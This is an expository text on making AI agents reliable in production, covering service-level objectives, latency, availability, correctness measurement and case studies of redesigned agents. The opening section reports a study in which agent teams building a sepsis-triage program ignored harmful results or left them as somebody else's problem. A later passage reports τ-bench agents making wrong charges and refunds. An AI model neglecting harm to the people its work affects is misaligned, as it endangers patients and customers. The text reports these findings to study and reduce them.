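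Dividing work among copies of one model can greatly improve or worsen the result. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a lead agent scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a team of agents that didn't communicate scored 17.0% on average, compared with 56.8% for a single agent.

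A team of agents can also choose differently from a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

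In one setup, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, and all nine ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

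Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in the team kept to their own parts and were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's problem. A group chat and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program.

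None of these changes added a model, so the model count stayed at one, which makes it a poor guide to how much testing an agent needs. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on another, so developers can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or tests on a different task. They have to test the team on the work it will do.

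## Service-level objectives and how to measure them for agents

Tests can measure how often an agent succeeds and how long it takes, but a team still has to decide what is good enough for its users. Companies that run large online services often use service-level objectives to make this decision. Google's guides to site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running, explain the method in detail.

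### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

A service-level indicator is a measure of a service's quality, such as the share of insurance reviews that finish within two minutes. A service-level objective sets a target for the indicator over a stated period, such as 95% each month. A service-level agreement is a contract with users that specifies consequences, such as a refund, for missing the objective. According to Google, a target is almost certainly an objective rather than an agreement if missing it has no explicit consequence. Google also suggests setting a stricter target internally than the one promised to users, so the team has time to fix a problem before users notice.

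Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends expressing an indicator as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. The error budget is 100% minus the objective. If a service has a 99.9% objective and receives 3 million requests in four weeks, it can fail 3,000 of them. One outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

A team can also use the budget to decide when to stop making changes. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, explains that developers can release new features as long as some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the failures. For an agent, the freeze would also cover new prompts and model upgrades. But small services have very small budgets. With 1,000 insurance reviews a month and a 99.9% objective, one failure uses up the month's budget,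 so the team would need a lower objective or a longer measurement period.

Google advises against aiming for 100% reliability. Each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, costs more and benefits users less, since their own computers and networks fail more often than the service does. A team that allowed no failures could also never update its service, because changes are the main source of outages.

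This reasoning works best for failures that users can see. A nurse can reload a page that fails to load, but may act on an agent's wrong recommendation to refuse a scan. The Google engineers make an exception for antilock brakes and pacemakers, where a rare failure can also do serious harm.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose 90 of 100 insurance reviews take one minute and the other ten take ten minutes. The average is 1.9 minutes, which meets a two-minute target even though one nurse in ten waits ten minutes. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of reviews finish, is ten minutes, which shows the long waits.

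Average response times can also hide changes in the slowest requests. In an example from Google, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take 20 times as long. The response times of the slowest requests change greatly during the day while the average stays the same. Google also cites user studies in which people preferred a slightly slower system to one with very uneven response times.

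A team can set several thresholds to cover both typical and slow requests. Google gives the example of 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400. For the insurance agent, the equivalent might be 90% of reviews within two minutes and 99% within ten.

Percentiles can mislead too if they cover only finished tasks. If ten of 100 runs hit a step cap and produce nothing, leaving them out makes the agent look faster than it is. Google's fraction avoids this because it counts a review that never finishes as one that took longer than two minutes.

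The result also depends on where the team measures. A server's log misses requests that never reach the server, while a program on the user's device records them but takes more work to build. For example, callers to the GPT-Live freight-negotiation agent waited three times as long as the model's own timestamps indicated.

### When several services must all work

An agent can fail because a service it depends on is down. If a task needs $m$ services, service $i$ works a fraction $a_i$ of the time, and the services fail independently, then the task can run a fraction

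$$A = \prod_{i=1}^{m} a_i$$

of the time. Suppose the insurance agent needs a model provider and three databases, which hold the insurance plans, the doctors' notes and the clinical guidelines. If each is available 99.5% of the time, all four are available $0.995^4 = 98.0\%$ of the time. About one request in 50 would fail even if the model never made a mistake.

Real services don't fail independently. The task could run 99.5% of the time if the four services always failed at the same time, and 98.0% of the time if their outages never overlapped. The formula's result is almost exactly the lower figure, so it is close to the worst case. Amazon Web Services' *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude, partly because some dependencies have no published availability figures.

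Google's rule of thumb is that each critical dependency should have one more nine than the service that relies on it. *The Calculus of Service Availability* applies this to a service with a 99.99% target, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Five dependencies at 99.999% would use up 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. A service that depended on a model provider with 99.5% availability would fall far short of this target without a backup.

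The same article counts each dependency only once, however many parts of the system use it. This is right for long outages, which affect all of an agent's calls to a provider together. But if each call had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, only 82% of 40-call tasks would finish without an error.

Agents can often retry a failed call. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults, such as failed tool calls and login errors, with a probability of 20%. Most of the 15 models they tested did nearly as well with the faults as without them.

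Long runs are more likely to hit an outage than short ones. A service that goes down once a month for 3.6 hours is available 99.5% of the time, so a request that takes a second has a 0.5% chance of hitting the outage. A ten-hour run has about a 1.9% chance, because the outage can also begin while the agent is working. An agent that saves its progress can resume after the outage, but it will finish late.

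### Waiting for the slowest call

A task with parallel calls has to wait for the slowest of them. If each call is slow with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ calls is slow is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

*The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) gives the example of a server that usually responds in ten milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in 100. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers, the chance of a slow response is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

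They also measured this effect in a real Google service, where 99% of requests to individual servers finished within 10 milliseconds. When the service had to wait for all the servers, the 99th-percentile response time was 140 milliseconds. Waiting for only the fastest 95% would have halved it to 70 milliseconds.

Agents make fewer parallel calls, but their calls can be much slower. In the web-research test described earlier, one tool call in 20 took 70 seconds or more. An agent that ran ten such calls at once would wait at least 70 seconds in 40% of cases if the delays were independent.

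Calls made one after another cause a similar problem. If 99% of calls are fast, 18% of tasks with 20 calls will include at least one slow call. The blog post *Tail Scale* points out that a system can meet its percentile targets and still be slow overall for a substantial share of its clients. The team therefore needs an objective for the whole task as well as for each call.

One remedy for slow calls is a hedged request. The system waits until a call has taken longer than 95% of similar calls, then sends a copy to another server and uses whichever answer comes first. This adds about 5% to the number of calls. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending the copy after ten milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with 2% more requests.

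Hedging helps only if the delay comes from the server rather than the request. A second copy of a busy database may answer at once, but a model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem will probably need about as many on a second attempt. Hedging is also unsafe for actions such as payments, unless the receiving system can recognize duplicates.

### On time but wrong

In Google's worked example, a request counts as failed if the server returns an error code and as successful otherwise. The server returns no error code when an agent recommends the wrong decision in a well-written reply, so the agent could meet strict availability and latency objectives while repeatedly giving bad advice.

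Google says that correctness matters for every system but is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility, because it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. This division of work suits agents less well, because the model, prompts and tools all affect whether an answer is right, and the team that builds the agent controls most of them. Panellists at a 2026 webinar covered in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) highlighted silent failures and discussed the need to evaluate models continuously.

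Google describes two ways to measure correctness. A team can feed the system inputs whose correct outputs it knows, or check a sample of real outputs with a separate, more expensive method. For agents, the first is a test set and the second is usually expert review. A team can run a test set before each release, but the cases may not resemble real requests. Expert review uses real requests, though users may receive a wrong answer before anyone finds it.

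Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built test sets. They typically started with a set of questions and known answers, collected users' requests and feedback, and had experts check these and add good examples. The other 15 had no test set and relied on methods such as user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare versions of the agent by giving them to different users.

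### Expert samples, model judges and escalation

Seven of the interviewed teams already have experts check the answers that a model judge flags as doubtful and a sample of those it accepts. These checks can also provide a correctness indicator if the team weights the two groups properly.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 reviews in a week. The judge accepts 800 and escalates 200 to experts, who also check a sample of 40 accepted reviews (5%). They find 50 errors among the escalated reviews and one in the sample.

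| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated errors among accepted reviews | 1/40 × 800 | 20 |
| Agent's own correctness | (1,000 − 50 − 20) / 1,000 | 93% |
| Correctness after experts fix escalated reviews | (1,000 − 20) / 1,000 | 98% |
| Correctness of all checked reviews, unweighted | (240 − 51) / 240 | 79% |

The unweighted figure is far too low because the experts mostly saw reviews that the judge had marked as doubtful. The 98% figure describes what users receive, assuming the experts fix every error they see. The 93% figure is more useful for deciding whether the agent could work with less supervision.

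The estimate of 20 errors is very uncertain. One error in a sample of 40 is consistent with an error rate from about 0.1% to 13%, or from one to 105 errors among the 800 accepted reviews. If the experts found errors at the same rate for four weeks, the range would narrow to about 0.7% to 6.3%. A team could check a monthly objective more reliably than a weekly one, but would still struggle to tell a good month from a bad one.

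The escalation rate, the share of tasks that the system hands to a person, is easier to measure because nobody has to decide which answers are right. But an agent that never escalates may still get half its answers wrong, so a lower rate isn't always better. Google notes that an objective can have both a lower and an upper limit, which suits this indicator. If the rate is usually between 15% and 25%, a fall to 5% might mean that the agent has improved or that the judge has become too lenient. The expert sample can help the team find out which.

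Escalation works only if an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination and distinguish it from calibration, which means stated confidence matches the actual success rate. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the team decide which tasks to escalate.

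The researchers measured discrimination by pairing every successful task with every failed one and calculating how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 50%. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones on both of the study's benchmarks. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, but not on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where some of the newest models did worse. These agents rated their own work, whereas the interviewed teams use a judge. A team can calculate the same score for its judge if experts check enough answers at every level of confidence.

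### Repeated success on the same task

Three of the interviewed teams struggled to add agents to the automated tests they run before releasing software. Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so if it passes a test once, it will probably pass again. But an agent may fail a task that it solved the day before.

The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over a set of tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If $p_t$ is the agent's chance of success on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks, then

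$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^k \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different scores:

| Agent | Average success | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Solves every task 75% of the time | 75% | 32% | 99.6% |

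The second agent would look excellent in a prototype if its builders ran each task four times and kept the best result, but in daily use it could fail on any request. The first agent is easier to deploy because the team can find out which tasks the agent can't do and send those to people.

However, pass^4 does not measure the share of users who get a good result. If each request runs once, both agents satisfy 75% of users. Pass^4 is most useful when the same kind of request comes up repeatedly, such as when a nurse needs the same check for four patients in a row.

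Estimating pass^k takes several runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% would give 64%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times each. For each task, they calculated a consistency score of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same outcome and 0.36 if one differs. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

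The score should be reported with a correctness indicator, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1. Chance can also raise the score. Over five runs, an agent that succeeded randomly half the time would score 0.2 on average, even though its true consistency is zero.

The study's overall reliability score combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings. Over two years of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Many models were still sensitive to wording, so an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but fail when the user says "end my plan".

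Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules in the τ-bench tasks, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The results come from two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so other agents could behave differently. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, so the study used only the other 26. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is correct and confident looks inaccurate and overconfident.

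### How much a test set can support

A perfect result on a small test set supports only a modest objective. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is $f$ and the test cases are a random sample of real requests. The chance that it passes all $n$ cases is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

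For small $f$, $\ln(1-f)$ is approximately $-f$, so $f \approx 3/n$.

| Cases, all passed | Failure rate could be as high as | Success rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

One team told Pan and colleagues that it had spent months creating about 40 test cases, each with its own environment, problem and solution, and needed another six months to reach about 100. At roughly ten cases a month, it would take 20 more months to reach 300 and about 24 years to reach 3,000. A test set built this way would be too small to demonstrate 99.9% correctness, even if the agent were perfect.

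If the agent fails even one of 100 cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 4.7%, so the test supports a success rate of only about 95%. Running 40 cases five times each produces 200 results but still covers only 40 situations. The repetitions measure how consistent the agent is on those cases but don't show how it would handle a new one.

The bound also holds only if the team has not tuned the agent on the test cases. If developers rewrite the prompt until all 40 pass, a perfect result is weak evidence that the agent will handle other requests. They would need to set some cases aside and use them only for the final test.

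Real requests can provide a larger sample much faster. If experts need five minutes to judge each answer, they can check 300 in 25 hours. Having experts review every answer before anyone acts on it would also prevent most errors from doing harm during the pilot. This works best where an expert can recognize a wrong answer quickly. If the true outcome takes months to emerge, as it can with insurance decisions, the team may measure only whether the expert agreed with the agent.

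Latency is much easier to measure than correctness, because the system can time every request automatically. A service with 3,000 requests a day can check a 99.9% latency objective within days, while its correctness objective still depends on a few hundred expert judgments.

### What the interviewed teams do

None of the 20 teams reported applying standard availability targets, such as "five nines" (99.999%), to their agents. This casts some doubt on the idea that deployment brings formal service targets. The lack of such reports is probably not just because nobody asked, since the interview outline listed service-level objectives and agreements among the topics to cover first.

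There are good reasons not to aim for five nines of availability, which allows only about five minutes of downtime a year. An agent can't achieve this if its model provider is less reliable, and users of an overnight service may not notice a ten-minute outage. The teams were more concerned with whether the answers were right. Five of the cases also needed real-time responses, and the companies may have had availability targets for the platforms the agents ran on.

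Prototypes and research systems lack a latency limit slightly more often than deployed agents, and Pan and colleagues suggest this is because teams have not yet set production objectives for them. The survey didn't ask respondents why they had no limit, so this explanation is an inference. The interviews support it only partly, because they show that an agent can reach production without standard availability targets. A latency limit may also come from a user's complaint or a developer's rule of thumb rather than a formal objective.

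Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. They recommend stricter minimums for agents that act without human review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but it could be unacceptable for a service that issues refunds on its own.

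## How a service target changes a design: a worked example

This example uses an invented support agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, the delivery record and the returns policy, and then either pays the refund or explains why the customer isn't entitled to one. All the numbers are illustrative.

The prototype works through 40 steps in sequence. Each step takes six seconds on average, with a standard deviation of six seconds, and succeeds 99% of the time. The prototype needs four models from different providers, each available 99.5% of the time. It could give a good demonstration, because an audience will wait four minutes and the presenter can rerun a task that fails.

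Before the launch, the shop sets three objectives. It wants 95% of tasks to finish within 120 seconds, 97% of results to be either right or escalated to a person, and the agent to be available 99% of the time.

The prototype misses all three. Its tasks take 240 seconds on average. If the step times are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $6\sqrt{40}$, or about 38 seconds. The total roughly follows a bell curve, on which the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average:

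$$40 \times 6 + 1.645 \times 6\sqrt{40} \approx 302 \text{ seconds}$$

Only $0.99^{40}$, or 67%, of the results are right, and all four models are available together $0.995^4$, or 98.0%, of the time.

### A shorter run and a checker

The team cuts the run to ten steps. One lookup now fetches all the records the agent used to request separately, and ordinary code works out whether the order is still within the return period. The team also drops two models and adds a checker, which compares each result with the order records and catches 80% of the wrong results. A person handles every task the checker flags.

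| | Target | Prototype | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | | 40 | 10 |
| Required model services | | 4 | 2 |
| 95th percentile latency | 120 s | 302 s | 91 s |
| Right or escalated | 97% | 67% | 98.1% |
| Availability | 99% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Tasks sent to people | | none | at least 7.6% |

With ten steps, the agent gets 9.6% of results wrong. The checker flags most of these for people to handle (7.6% of all tasks), and the rest (1.9%) reach customers. The 7.6% is a minimum because a real checker also flags some correct results. If it flagged 5% of the correct results, people would have to handle about 12% of all tasks.

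The checker also adds response time and can reduce availability. If it adds an eleventh step, the 95th percentile rises to 99 seconds, which still meets the target. But if it needs a model from a third provider, availability falls to 98.5%. The team could avoid the drop by sending every result to a person while the checker is down.

The time target must also specify whether timing ends when a task is escalated or when the customer gets a final answer. If customers need a final answer within 120 seconds and people take longer than that to handle escalations, every escalated task is late. Escalated tasks make up 7.6% of the total, so they alone would cause the system to miss the 95% target.

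Merging steps helps only if the merged steps stay short. The redesign misses its time target if steps take more than 7.9 seconds each, so ten steps of 12 seconds would be too slow. Delays can also occur together. When a busy server slows every step of a task, the slowest tasks take longer than the formula predicts. The redesign would miss its target if the correlation between step times exceeded about 0.3.

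### What a better model changes

Suppose a new model raises the success rate per step to 99.9%. The team restores the 40 steps and four services but keeps the checker. The share of results that are right or escalated is 99.2%, well above the target. However, the 95th percentile response time is still 302 seconds and availability still 98.0%.

The longest run that each target allows shows the difference more clearly:

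| Success per step | Correctness target, no checker | Correctness target, with checker | Time target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 steps | 16 steps | 13 steps |
| 99.9% | 30 steps | 162 steps | 13 steps |

At 99% accuracy, the checker and the time target allow the agent about the same number of steps. At 99.9%, errors would not require a stop until step 162, but the agent would run out of time after step 13. More accurate models therefore relax the limit on autonomy before those on time and availability.

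A new model may also be faster. To finish 40 steps on time, each step would have to take about 2.4 seconds instead of six. That is a larger speedup than GPT-6 Astra showed over GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's computer-use test. The new model might also need fewer steps for the same refund. Neither improvement would make the providers' services more reliable.

### Changing one target at a time

If the shop tightened the time target to 30 seconds, the agent could take only two steps. It could look up an order and report its status, but hardly settle a dispute. Loosening the target to 180 seconds would let the ten-step agent rerun each flagged task once. If the second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, the share of tasks sent to people would fall from 7.6% to 0.6%, and 97.9% of tasks would still be done correctly or escalated.

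A stricter correctness target of 99% would limit the agent to five steps at 99% accuracy each. The team could instead keep ten steps and improve the checker until it caught 90% of wrong results. More tasks would then go to people, making up at least 8.6% of the total.

An availability target of 99.9% would rule out depending on even one service that is available 99.5% of the time. The team would have to give each of its two models a backup from another provider. If outages were independent, a model and its backup would both be down 0.0025% of the time, and the agent would be available 99.995% of the time. The agent would use four services, like the prototype, but could work without any one of them. An availability target limits how many models an agent can depend on without a backup, but it also gives the team a reason to add backups.

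Removing the time target changes the design most. Suppose customers are happy to get their answer the next morning. The agent can then wait out most outages, so it can use all four models. Forty steps at 99% accuracy each would still miss the correctness target, because 6.6% of results would be wrong and get past the checker. But the team now has time to split the run into four blocks of ten steps, check each block and repeat those that fail. This raises the share of correct results to 92%. A final check that catches 80% of the remaining errors brings the share that is either correct or escalated to 98.4%.

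That final check has to use different evidence, such as the payment record, because repeating the earlier check would probably miss the same errors. With this addition, the overnight agent can keep the prototype's 40 steps and four models.

### Shorter runs in real systems

Published accounts of a system before and after a redesign can show that a team simplified it. It's hard to tell from a survey whether teams simplified their agents or simple agents were more likely to reach users. But most of the before-and-after accounts come from the companies themselves, and they describe projects that survived. Lorica reports that only 12% of AI proofs of concept at the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie came into wide use.

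*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the invented redesign, an Amazon agent that diagnoses alarms in the area where a warehouse sorts and loads packages. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points and evaluates three to ten of them per alarm. Originally, a sub-agent wrote new code for each decision, which took 10 to 20 model calls. The team then had a stronger model write and test a small program for each decision in advance, so the deployed agent could run the program instead.

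Median response time in production fell by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The sub-agent had sometimes used the wrong measurement or misreported a correct conclusion, and a fixed program doesn't vary in this way from one run to the next.

The programs return such short answers that the main agent could call them directly. In a test with the same model and software, removing the sub-agent cut the median response time by another 62%, but the 99th percentile by only 30%. A team with a target for its slowest requests would therefore have gained much less than a team with a target for the median.

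Amazon's time limit also ruled out large models. Small ones did not follow the procedure reliably until the team fine-tuned them on a larger model's successful runs.

Salesforce made a similar change to Agentforce, its platform for customer-service agents, after some responses took 20 seconds. Salesforce's *How We Rearchitected the Agentforce Runtime to Minimize Latency* reports a 70% reduction in latency. The customer now sees the first words after two model calls instead of four. The engineers also replaced the general model that sorted requests by topic with a small specialized one that was 30 times as fast, and they paid for a premium service from OpenAI. They made more than 30 changes in all, so the 70% figure doesn't show how much each one contributed.

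In the proof of concept for one retailer's agent on the same platform, the model interpreted complicated order records and applied business rules, and small differences in a customer's wording could change the outcome. Pal and Hardebeck report in *How Agentforce Achieved 3–5x Faster Response Times While Solving Enterprise-Scale Architectural Complexity* that engineers moved the rules into ordinary code and merged several model calls into one before launch. Response time fell by 75%. Handling each request became simpler, but the system as a whole grew because the retailer chose a separate agent for each of its brands.

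Making fewer model calls doesn't always save time. HockeyStack, whose agents do marketing and sales work, began by giving whole workflows to single agents. Gündüz reports in *Optimizing Latency and Cost in Multi-Agent Systems* that splitting the work into smaller, narrower model calls improved speed, cost and reliability. Ten 12-second steps would be too slow for the refund agent, but combining steps can also be slow if it produces a long prompt and a long answer.

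Research systems can also become much faster once someone optimizes them for time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared an earlier method of coordinating agents with a new one that takes time into account. On a Python coding test with the same model, the new method cut the time per problem from 101 seconds to 39 and raised the score from 94.9% to 97.0%. Some of a prototype's running time may therefore be unnecessary, and remain only because nobody had a reason to remove it.

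### Deployed agents that gained autonomy

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services, became simpler and more autonomous at the same time. In *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (2025), the Microsoft engineer sanchitmehta explains that the team didn't trust the model at first, so it gave the model a separate, restricted tool for every action. The team soon had more than 100 tools, and later more than 50 specialized agents that passed work to one another. The agents almost always failed on problems that needed more than four handoffs. The team replaced these tools and agents with five core tools and a few general agents, and reliability improved.

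The agent still did best on the kinds of incidents for which engineers had prepared plans and database queries. The team then gave it a workspace of files with source code, instructions and notes from earlier investigations, and a sandbox where it could run any command. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026) reports that the agent's score on new kinds of incidents rose from 45% to 75%. The score is based on whether the on-call engineer judged that the investigation had addressed the actual cause.

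Better models may account for some of this gain. The agent's freedom also has limits. When it repairs its own software, for instance, engineers review its proposed changes before merging them.

Cursor's Bugbot, which looks for bugs in proposed code changes, changed in a similar way. An early version examined each code change several times in parallel, with the parts in a different order each time, and kept only the bugs that several passes found. Cursor later let the agent decide where to look and which tools to use. Cursor's *Building a better Bugbot* calls this the biggest leap in about 40 major experiments. Over those experiments, the share of reported bugs that developers fixed before merging rose from about 52% to over 70%. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* later put the share at 78%.

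Bugbot could have more freedom and still be fast. *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, 2026) reports that 90% of reviews finished in under three minutes after a further update, which included a new version of Cursor's own model. Bugbot's errors also do little harm, because a developer can ignore a mistaken comment.

An agent can take fewer steps after gaining freedom, so a lower step count doesn't always mean that an agent is more restricted. Vercel, a web hosting company, replaced 18 specialized tools with one that runs any command, so that its data agent could search the company's files freely. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that the agent took 42% fewer steps and ran 3.5 times as fast.

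Some of these results could be partly due to chance, since agents vary between runs. AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product* recommends measuring this variation before changing anything. The AWS team ran one sub-agent seven times on the same incident, and it found four of the six relevant clues in one run and five in another. A developer who compared one run before a change with one run after it could mistake this difference for an improvement.

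These teams probably chose different designs largely because their work differs. Amazon's agent follows a procedure whose decisions its developers could list in advance, but nobody can list every fault that a cloud service may have. A sample investigation by AWS's incident agent took 25 minutes and 454 recorded operations. Even in customer support, a script can be too narrow. Lorica reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people, but doesn't prescribe every step its agents take on the others.

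### More calls and models to save time

A shorter response-time target can also make an agent more complex. Gradient Labs' text-based support agent for financial companies took tens of seconds to answer. When Gradient Labs added a voice version, it found that callers hung up after waiting two to five seconds. ZenML's *Building Low-Latency Voice AI Agents with Workflow Orchestration Trade-offs* (2026) summarizes how the engineers responded.

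The text agent identified the customer's question, wrote an answer and then checked it. The voice agent did all three at once, preparing answers to every question the caller might have asked and discarding the irrelevant ones. To avoid slow responses, the engineers also sent each request three times, sometimes to different models, and used whichever answer arrived first. These changes shortened the chain of steps but increased the number of calls and models.

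The same method could bring the invented 40-step agent under its time limit. If step times follow an exponential distribution and the copies are independent, the fastest of three copies of a step takes two seconds on average instead of six. The 95th percentile of total task time then falls from 302 seconds to about 101. The agent would make up to 120 calls per task. As with hedged requests, the team could duplicate only harmless actions such as lookups.

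Gradient Labs also gave up some resilience. Its text agent could recover from a crash and reply a few minutes later, but a caller would have hung up by then. To respond faster, the engineers dropped a guarantee that every parallel task would start. Temporal, which makes the workflow software they used, also describes the project as trading resilience for speed.

### From frameworks to custom code

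Temporal's software had been starting Gradient Labs' parallel tasks one after another, which could delay them by several seconds, so the engineers wrote their own library. Even then, Temporal's software added 100 to 200 milliseconds to each reply. That delay hardly matters for an agent that takes minutes, but it can use up a large part of the time a voice agent has to reply.

Many teams avoid ready-made agent frameworks, which supply the agent loop, tool connections and coordination between agents. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own code. Two teams had experimented with frameworks such as CrewAI, then switched to custom code for production to reduce their dependence on outside software.

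The interviewees gave three main reasons for writing their own code. Some needed to connect the agent to internal systems that a framework didn't support well. Others found the basic loop simple enough to write themselves and saw no reason to maintain a large framework. In some companies, security rules prohibited certain outside libraries. Prototypes rarely face these problems, because they can use sample data and ignore company policy. But 61% of survey respondents used a framework, so using one doesn't prevent an agent from reaching production.

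At least one company, Datai, moved in the opposite direction, replacing its hand-written code for parallel work, error handling and conversation storage with the Agno framework. Agno's *How Datai turned a fragile multi-agent prototype into a production system* reports that response time fell from 2.5 minutes to about 25 seconds. Agno has an interest in making its product look good, and Datai might have achieved much of the gain by rewriting its own code instead, since a team building an agent for the second time knows where the first version was slow.
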